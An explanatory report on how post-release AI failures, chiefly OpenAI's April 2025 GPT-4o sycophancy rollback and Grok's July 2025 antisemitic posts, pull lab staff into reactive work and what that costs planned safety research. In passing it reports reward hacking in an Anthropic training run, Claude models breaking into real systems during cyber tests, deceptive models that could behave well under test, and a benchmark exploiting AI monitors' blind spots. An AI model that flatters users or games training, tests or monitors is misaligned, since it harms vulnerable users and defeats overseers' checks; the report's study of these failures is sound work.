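# How post-launch incidents draw AI lab safety researchers into reactive work, and what it costs planned research

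## Planned safety research and the work an incident brings

AI labs are companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A safety researcher is a lab employee whose main job is to study how these models can go wrong and how to make them safe or aligned. A model is aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend. Product, policy, security and operations staff also contribute to safety, but this research is not their main job.

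Much of safety researchers' work is planned research, meaning studies they choose in advance for what they expect to learn. But models sometimes misbehave after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages. After such a failure, someone at the company has to find the cause, patch the model, write new tests and respond to outsiders, all at short notice. When safety researchers do this reactive work, they have less time for planned research.

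### How a lab trains and releases a chat model

A chat model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units with connections of adjustable strength. It learns its behaviour from examples, rather than having programmers write it out line by line. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model to a purpose, which takes less computing power but a great deal of human labour.

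OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's longer account of the GPT-4o update, describes post-training in two steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's written principles for model behavior), and whether users like it. The choice and weighting of signals shape the finished model, so a lab can unintentionally weaken one signal by adding another.

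People use the model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Such a system may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. It usually has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A lab can rewrite the system prompt without retraining any model, so changing it is the quickest way to intervene.

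Before a release the lab runs evaluations, which are repeatable tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. In spring 2025 OpenAI used test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety evaluations and hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt. The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and the company looked at their ratings and patterns of use. Only some of these tests were launch-blocking, meaning they could stop a release by themselves. The launch-blocking safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those tests more to track overall progress than to block launches.

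A model can also keep changing after its release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training and could have introduced new problems.

Better testing would catch more of these failures, though probably not all. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons. People use general-purpose models in more ways than a test programme can cover. Some failures arise only when a model meets other software, other organisations or determined attackers, and some harms build up over time. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Users and developers can also make a model more capable after its release, for instance by connecting it to new tools, and the earlier test results then no longer describe the model in use.

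### The staff a failure may call on

Alignment researchers study the risks of models and ways to keep them helpful, honest and harmless. Interpretability researchers look inside the network to explain what it does. Anthropic's *Research* page lists a team for each. OpenAI has advertised a job, *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, in a comparable group with a mandate to understand misalignment risks "far in advance of when they can pose harm". The person hired will also influence product launches, so even this forward-looking job is connected to the company's daily business.

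Evaluation teams measure what models can do and how they behave. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses what new models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI's Preparedness team monitors and predicts dangerous capabilities and, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, also keeps safeguards on track to address them. Many people on such teams are safety researchers, and for some of them, dealing with failures in deployed models is planned work. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Oversight and System Mitigations* describes a team that works on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) and turns "real-world failures into training signals". Counting all of that team's incident work as lost research would overstate how much research incidents displace.

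Model behaviour teams shape a model's tone and personality. OpenAI's had roughly 14 researchers when the company merged it into the larger Post Training group in August 2025, according to a staff memo reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025). OpenAI still has a team of this kind in post-training, and its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advertisement asks for candidates who are "passionate about product-driven research". Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, falls within this team's field. Its members do research, but much of it serves the product, so an incident that keeps them busy does not by itself show that anyone was pulled away from safety research.

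Misuse and policy staff enforce the rules on what customers may do with a model. At Anthropic, this is the job of an organisation called Safeguards, which has an on-call rota. Anthropic's job advertisement *Incident Response Manager, Enforcement* seeks someone to run the rota, handle urgent cases that involve the policy, legal, product and communications teams, and manage referrals to the police. Anthropic has also set up a Safeguards Research Team alongside Safeguards to work on monitoring and on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions). Its members are safety researchers deliberately placed close to operations.

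Security and product engineers make up a much larger reserve. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that researchers moved from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. The company made these changes because it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. This is good evidence that a lab can move staff in large numbers, but it doesn't show safety researchers leaving planned research for an incident, since the people who moved came from product work and model training and moved towards safety.

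The boundaries between these groups also change. OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in model, product and launch decisions. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. The merger may also bring safety researchers closer to the products that fail, although Chen's memo was about decisions before launch.

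### What planned research looks like

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a study of "modular pretraining", in which researchers looked for a way to confine dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and harmless uses, to separate modules of a language model that a developer could switch on or off. In May the blog had published SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of transcripts that exploit blind spots in the AI monitors that check other AI systems. The June issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, included early results on a version of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The team expected to publish more on some of its new lines of work over the following months.

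Planned safety research projects usually take months. Newcomers in the Anthropic Fellows Program spend four months on one empirical project, and Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. OpenAI (2026) planned its Safety Fellowship to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, a little under five months. Both programmes set their length in advance, but staff projects can take longer. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an older interview that the "sleeper agents" study had been a large part of the previous six to twelve months. The study found that standard safety training does not always remove hidden bad behaviour from a model.

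Perez also described a much looser way of working, in which a researcher has an idea, spends a day on quick experiments, writes them up for colleagues and decides from their reactions whether to continue. So a good deal of planned research never appears on a schedule, and when an incident displaces one of these ideas, there may be no record of it.

### What counts as a post-launch incident

A post-launch incident is a failure of a model or AI product that comes to light after its release to users and forces the company to respond. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* instead defines an incident by actual harm and calls a potential danger a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents by their effects. Those definitions suit regulators, but the forced response matters more for a question about researchers'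 time, because a fault that harmed nobody can still occupy a team for weeks.

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software bug by finding and correcting the faulty lines. A model that learned its behaviour from data and reward signals has no such lines, and several changes that each looked harmless may together produce a fault. In the blog post *2nd May 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update to a good report on a service outage, "except here the incident in question was an AI personality bug".

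A failure that a lab catches before release puts less pressure on its staff. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that a model still in training was reward hacking, or earning its rewards by fooling the training process. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed. No customer had the faulty version, so the company could choose its own pace.

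A misuse report concerns a person who uses the model for prohibited purposes. Enforcement staff can often resolve it by acting against the user, without anyone studying the model. The report becomes a post-launch incident if it shows that a safeguard does not work.

Some serious cases fall outside the definition but bring the same work. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. These failures happened in testing, not in a released product, but they are included here because Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of its response.

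### The tasks that follow, in order

O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-part scheme from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. The work after an incident can be broken down further into seven tasks.

1. Detect the failure. The first sign may come from user complaints, usage data or the press. It can also take a deliberate search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents. A fourth turned up later, and the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.
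2. Judge how severe it is. Someone has to decide who must know and whether the model can stay in service. O'Brien and colleagues advise labs to settle the triggers and the decision-makers beforehand.
3. Contain it. The lab limits the damage before it knows the cause. It can block certain users, cap how often people may use the model, filter outputs, forbid some uses or shut the model down. It can also change the system prompt or carry out a rollback, which replaces the release with an earlier version. OpenAI did both with GPT-4o.
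4. Diagnose the cause. Anthropic's investigators read the models' written reasoning, then re-ran the models from chosen points with the evidence altered to see whether their actions changed. They also used interpretability methods to inspect the models' internal activity. Even so, they found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning that worried them most.
5. Repair the model or the system. This may mean new training data, different reward signals or better filters, and then a new round of checks.
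6. Add tests, so that the next model does not fail in the same way unnoticed. Anthropic added, among others, a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area.
7. Explain what happened. The usual form is a postmortem, a written account of what went wrong, why, and what will change. Users, journalists, regulators and courts may all want answers. Haste has a price here, too. Anthropic's first report called its incidents closer to operational failures, and the company later withdrew that reading in favour of misalignment.

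The tasks overlap, and a late finding can send people back to an earlier one. The tasks also require different skills. Engineers who run the product can roll back a model without knowing why it misbehaved. Diagnosis, retraining and designing new evaluations are much closer to safety researchers' daily work, so those tasks are the most likely to draw them in.

Public accounts of incidents rarely identify who did the work. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o repair lists what the company did and promised to do, but doesn't name the teams responsible. Anthropic's use of interpretability makes it very likely that safety researchers took part in its investigation, but a list of methods doesn't show how many hours they spent or which projects they delayed. The two things to find out about any incident are how much of the reactive work falls on safety researchers and what they leave undone in the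 meantime.

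## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback, step by step

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a good case to study because both OpenAI and its employees have described what happened. The company published two accounts within eight days of the first rollout. Later that year, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) described the debate inside the company, based on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

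### Before the launch

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By then the rate at which people returned to the chatbot each day or week had become an important measure of success. Engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, hoping to improve its science, coding and intuition. OpenAI ran A/B tests with some users on the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

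The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". According to one member, the team reported that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In its 2 May postmortem, OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts can be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review, which would mean that the company knew about the problem but had no procedure for acting on it.

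OpenAI chose to trust good metrics over the impressions of a few experienced people. If it had held HH back, staff could have looked for the cause of the problem at their own pace. Because it released HH, they had to do that work under a deadline, while hundreds of millions of people were using the model.

### Eight days in April and May

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* listed better memory, better problem-solving and "subtle changes" to the way the model responded. Sam Altman, the chief executive, praised the new personality on X. But he conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flatters) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

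Complaints came quickly. ChatGPT advised one user to put $30,000 into a joke business idea, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In one of the more worrying cases, described in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking the truth.

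OpenAI's staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they knew the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt. Willison (2025) compared the old and new wording, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The change replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, announced that the original system message had had unintended effects and that the company had found an antidote. This first public diagnosis was wrong. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was only a stopgap.

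Training had made the model flatter users, so new instructions could restrain the flattery but not remove it. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, called system prompts too blunt a tool for teaching a model something as delicate as how to disagree gracefully. Tests on much newer models support her view. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with a prompt that put accuracy first. The second prompt cut the failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 27.4% to 3.1%. But on 110 other scenarios, which test whether a model still validates users when they deserve it, its failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. All eight models got worse on these scenarios, and about half of the new failures were severe. A prompt patch can therefore replace one fault with another, so someone has to check for new faults.

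On Monday 28 April OpenAI started the rollback, and the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong. Turley recalled thinking they had to solve the problem "frickin' quickly". The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Free users got the older version overnight, and Altman told paying users they would have it later on Tuesday.

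At the same time, staff had to explain the failure to the public. OpenAI's short post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April and attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. Jang answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called this first explanation "paper thin". The long postmortem followed on Friday 2 May. Mowshowitz and two former employees welcomed it, though Mowshowitz still wanted more detail.

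### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to its training process separately, then combines them in one updated model. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone and were meant to improve the use of feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among other things. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

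An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer earns 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.4 from user ratings, while a flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 90% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The primary signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin, but training now pushes the model towards flattery, and checking each signal separately would not reveal the problem.

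The employees' account, as reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, is simpler. Several teams examined the ingredients of HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI more cautiously called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers would normally measure each change's effect by removing the changes one at a time. OpenAI did not describe such an experiment, and whether it ran one is unknown. The experiment would take several training runs and people who understand reward signals.

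It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, read the postmortem as describing their first use as an additional reward, and thought including them at all was risky. But OpenAI had described the ratings in its 29 April post as a regular part of how it teaches its models. The change may have been in the form of the signal or its weight.

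### Why testing missed the problem

OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, even though sycophancy was against its Model Spec. A researcher had already described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. The results of the tests OpenAI did run before the launch, including behavioural tests, generally looked good because those tests didn't cover sycophancy.

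The A/B test had a different weakness. Its measures included thumbs ratings and which of two answers users preferred. If people tend to reward flattery in the moment, a model trained partly on their ratings will also do well on a test based on them. The test could show that users liked HH, but not that they liked it for a bad reason. A/B tests also report averages over a short period, whereas the harm came later and fell on a small number of people.

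Soon after the rollback, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) whether a sycophancy test would have stopped the launch. He thought the company should certainly have had one, but he noted that a test has to measure the right thing and that someone has to decide which score is too high. OpenAI would probably have compared HH with the version then in ChatGPT, which already tended to flatter users, so the increase in sycophancy might have looked smaller than it should.

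Sycophancy is also hard to reduce to one number. *syco-bench*, a public test by the developer Tim Duffy, has four parts, which measure how far a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, favours an idea because the user had it, and plays along with delusions. Scores on the four parts are only weakly related, so a model that passes one may fail another. Conversation length also matters. In *FIGS*, 94% of the failures that graders cited came after the model's first reply, so a test that scores only the first reply would have missed nearly all of them.

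The people who talked to HH at length came closest to catching the problem. But they had no threshold for their judgement and no formal power to stop a release, and all the quantitative results supported releasing HH.

### The restored version was sycophantic too

The rollback restored GG, a version OpenAI had released on 27 March and described as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman had already written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of those updates. eWeek also traced the flattery to the March update at the time.

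OpenAI could have gone back to a version earlier than GG, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding that had come with GG. The same training changes had produced both the gains and the flattery, so a rollback could not remove only the flattery. The company restored GG, which users had complained about less, and adjusted its system prompt. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

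The release notes list no later update to GPT-4o's personality. The next substantial fix came with a new model, GPT-5, on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that changing a system prompt is easy but has less effect than changing post-training, and that OpenAI post-trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. GPT-4o stayed available until 13 February 2026. It was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

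Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, thought people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". On this view, users noticed the sycophancy of HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, because its flattery was absurd. GG, the earlier version OpenAI restored, flattered people less blatantly and remained the default for months. OpenAI quickly removed the version that had embarrassed it, but fixing the underlying behaviour required slower work on training, and some of the harm to users in distress happened in the meantime.

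### Who did the work, and whether it displaced research

Few of the people named in connection with the response are safety researchers. Turley runs a product, McLaughlin designs models, and Jang led the team that shaped ChatGPT's personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people in the war room only as the teams that work on ChatGPT, and they credit the diagnosis to "various teams". Safety researchers may have been among them, since OpenAI's reward signals include safety, but no public account mentions their presence or a safety project that stopped. The evidence therefore shows that product and model-behaviour staff did urgent work, but not that safety researchers were diverted.

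OpenAI already had relevant research that it was not using. Its postmortem mentioned "research workstreams" on mirroring (a model's imitation of the user) and emotional reliance, and admitted that these had not become part of the deployment process. In autumn 2024, well before the incident, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology carried out a planned study in this area. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use the chatbot daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, which was a useful warning sign.

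The incident exposed how late OpenAI was in adopting that work rather than displacing it, and adoption remained slow afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company had no release test for emotional reliance when it launched its August version of GPT-5. It later ran a new test on that version, and 50.7% of the responses complied with its policies, compared with 97.6% for an update of 3 October. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models handled badly, so the first score is a poor guide to ordinary use. Five months passed between the postmortem and the update that OpenAI checked with this test. Part of the delay may reflect the difficulty of the problem, since OpenAI had explained in August that emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare.

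OpenAI was already working on sycophancy evaluations in April and decided after the incident to speed up that work. This is better described as reprioritisation than as displacement, because people did work the company had already planned, but sooner and under pressure. Speeding up one project normally takes time from another, so other work probably lost some time. No source identifies who built the tests or what they would otherwise have done that spring.

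There is no public record of a delayed project, a researcher who moved from planned work to the incident, or a missed deadline that would show displacement. The most reasonable reading is that OpenAI took up emotional reliance late and reprioritised sycophancy tests, perhaps with some small displacements that nobody recorded.

Any shortage of safety research at OpenAI in 2025 may also have come from earlier staff losses. Georgetown Law's paper notes that the company dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on the safety of future systems, in May 2024, and that nearly half of its researchers on the safety of highly capable AI reportedly left in the following months. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the update. The paper does not show that these losses caused the missing sycophancy test. But an understaffed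 team has less capacity to handle an incident, and it would be wrong to blame the incident for research that had stopped a year earlier.

### The promises and what became of them

Most of the promises OpenAI made in the two posts require further work from staff, and some of that work recurs with every release. The verdicts below rest on public evidence up to August 2026, when the release notes end.

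| Promise | Work that it creates | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process | Build a test, keep it current and run it on new models | Yes, at least for GPT-5 |
| Treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking and approve behaviour explicitly | Review and decide before every launch | Cannot be checked |
| Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight | More hours of expert testing | Cannot be checked |
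| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | Recruit testers and study their feedback | No public sign |
| Improve evaluations, including those for the Model Spec | Design and validate new tests | Partly |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | Write notes for each update | Partly |
| Give more weight to long-term user satisfaction | Redesign feedback signals | Cannot be checked |
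| Offer several default personalities | Train and test each one | Yes |
| Seek broader public input on default behaviour | Collect views and revise the rules | Yes |

Of OpenAI's promises, the one to test for sycophancy has the best evidence that it was kept, and the company went further than it had promised. For GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On the company's offline evaluation, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

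These are OpenAI's own measurements of a trait it had trained the model to avoid, so outside tests are a useful check. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reported that GPT-5 in ChatGPT pushed back more and flattered less than GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The paper also compared tests of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in mid-August and early October 2025, and found that the pattern of good and bad behaviour had completely reversed. A team with a sycophancy test therefore has to keep running it, because an old result may no longer describe the current product.

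OpenAI also widened its other evaluations. In October 2025, it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that baseline safety testing for future models would include emotional reliance. *GPT-5.5 Instant* shows that OpenAI was still testing for this in 2026 and by then also used simulated users to look for problems that emerge only in long conversations. It is not publicly known whether the company has an evaluation for every principle in the Model Spec, as Adler hoped.

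OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. The release notes now cover quite small changes, such as a January 2026 adjustment to the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2's default personality. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* provided safety evaluations for an update to an existing model. In June 2025 the notes listed known limitations for a voice update and a new model, but the entries for several later updates to ChatGPT's everyday model mention only improvements. In February 2026 the company disclosed that in January it had unintentionally lowered a setting for the model's thinking time.

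The two promises about choice and public input are easier to confirm. Users could pick a personality such as "candid" or "quirky" by the end of November 2025, and OpenAI revised the Model Spec that September, partly in response to public comments. The release notes mention no alpha phase. OpenAI had promised one only "in some cases", so it may have run small trials without announcing them.

OpenAI has not shown how it now uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI did not commit in its postmortem to stop using them as a reward, a practice he considered the underlying fault. In July 2025, researchers at Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

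The promise to let behaviour problems block a launch matters most for later workload, because staff don't have to rush to repair failures that are stopped before release. OpenAI has not published an example of a launch it blocked for this reason. In June 2025 it rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. This time the company's own automated monitoring detected the problem, through an increase in content flags, but again only after release. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH also remained. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

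## Quick fixes outside the model: Grok in July 2025 and after

xAI had to repair its chatbot Grok again and again in 2025, and each time the repairs it described left alone the model's weights, the connection strengths that it learns in training. Repairs outside the weights are much faster than retraining, and engineers can usually make them without help from safety researchers.

### What these repairs can and cannot fix

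An edit to the system prompt takes effect as soon as engineers deploy it, so the work takes hours at most. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond, so a prompt edit can do a lot of good or a lot of damage. It works best when the prompt caused the fault, but the prompt did not cause the fault behind OpenAI's weekend patch of April 2025.

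Engineers can also add a simple output filter within a day, but it catches only what they built it to recognise. X, Musk's social network, looked for child sexual abuse material mainly by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones. An image that AI had just edited would not match anything in the database, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin.

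Disabling a feature is the surest way to stop a failure, since it works even when nobody knows the cause. But it takes the feature away from everyone and leaves the underlying problem in place, so it mostly gives developers time to find a fix. Deleting posts addresses only harm the model has already done, and copies may survive elsewhere.

Retraining can change how a model tends to behave, including in situations that no prompt writer foresaw. But it is slow (100 days passed between OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback and GPT-5), and it can introduce new faults. It is also the wrong remedy if a bad instruction caused the problem, because the retrained model would receive the same instruction.

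### Sixteen hours in July

Grok has its own app and also replies publicly on X to anyone who tags @grok in a post. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend the company added an instruction to Grok's published system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as The Verge reported on 7 July.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some code that prepares the input for the @grok bot. The change accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, according to the company's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the full statement and lists the instructions, which told Grok, among other things, to be "maximally based" (slang for boldly unconcerned with what others think), to distrust mainstream authority and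 media, and to reply "just like a human".

The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to extremism. Turkey blocked some of its content after Grok insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians, according to Maginative.

Staff noticed the replies that morning and began to investigate, but they did not disable @grok until 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. By then the update had been live for 16 hours, including at least three after staff noticed the problem. About an hour after the shutdown, xAI announced on Grok's account that it was deleting posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

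To find the cause, staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad replies stopped. They blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Matching the tone of a thread full of hateful posts meant writing hateful replies, and xAI concluded that the three lines had led Grok to reinforce whatever users had already written.

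xAI deleted the old instructions and reworked the surrounding system. It then replayed the posts and threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the new version handled them properly, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It apologised late on Friday 11 July and promised to publish the new system prompt. The diagnosis was good work for three days, and more specific than OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, although it was also an easier problem. Staff can remove a line from a prompt and test the result in minutes, without a new training run.

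### Was the model at fault?

In its statement xAI called the root cause "independent of the underlying language model". But on 12 July, around the time of the apology, Musk wrote on X that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt. He said he had failed because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the large general model underlying the chatbot. He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

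The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different problems. xAI was explaining why Grok changed overnight. By its account, the model had stayed the same, so the trigger had to be elsewhere, and the bad replies stopped when staff removed the old lines. Musk was describing the lasting difficulty of steering Grok away from answers he considered "woke" without making it extremist.

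Still, xAI's tests do not rule out the model itself as a cause. An ablation can show that Grok would not have praised Hitler without a certain line in its instructions, but not that any model given that line would have done so. Testing that would require giving the same instructions to a differently trained model, and xAI's statement mentions no such test. In April 2025, ChatGPT had a comparable instruction to match the user's vibe and never produced anything similar, though it wasn't replying in threads full of extremist posts.

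Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who led the company's research tools, blames the model more directly. He sued xAI in June 2026 for wrongful dismissal. According to his lawyers' complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), Kim began to study Grok's political and racial bias in June 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and early results pointed to biases that required better training. The complaint alleges that xAI instead tried to counter them with clumsy instructions, and that these produced the July posts.

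These are the claims of one side in a lawsuit, and they fit the dates imperfectly. The complaint refers to bias in the Grok 4 models, but Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 only on 9 July, the day after the outburst. xAI and its owner SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The old instructions most likely triggered the posts, and the model's training probably affected how extreme they became, though nobody outside xAI can tell how much.

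xAI had planned the launch of Grok 4 before the incident. There was little point in retraining a model it was about to replace, and the new one came out two days before the company explained what had gone wrong with the old one. Grok 4 soon had faults of its own, which Willison (2025) described on 15 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the meme about "MechaHitler" and gave that as an answer. When they asked what it thought about something, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The company again edited the prompt, telling Grok not to rely on outside sources about its own identity and to base its answers on independent analysis rather than on Musk's stated beliefs. It later extended one of the new lines with the words "even when asked", which suggests that the first wording had left a gap.

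### The failures before and after

Grok had similar failures before and after the July posts. The table lists the cause that xAI, X or Musk gave for each.

| Failure | Stated cause | Repair | Did the repair cover the next failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Grok ignores sources that say Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | One employee changed the prompt | xAI reversed the change | No. Someone altered the prompt again in May |
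| May 2025: Grok brings up "white genocide" in unrelated replies | An "unauthorized modification" of the prompt | Reviews of prompt changes, published prompts, constant monitoring | Partly. In July, old instructions came in through a code change |
| 8 July 2025: antisemitic posts | A code change revived old instructions | Feature disabled, posts and instructions deleted, new checks | No. Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" meme online |
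| Mid-July 2025: Grok 4 gives a Hitler surname and looks up Musk's views | Web searches on questions about itself | New lines in the prompt | No. The next failure involved images |
| December 2025 and January 2026: sexualised images of real people | Users' requests and "adversarial hacking" of prompts | Account suspensions, a paid-only limit, blocks in some countries | Did not fully stop this one |

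In February, users discovered the instruction by asking Grok to show its reasoning. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture (Fortune, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). Reversing the change fixed Grok's answers, but an employee could still alter the prompt without a review.

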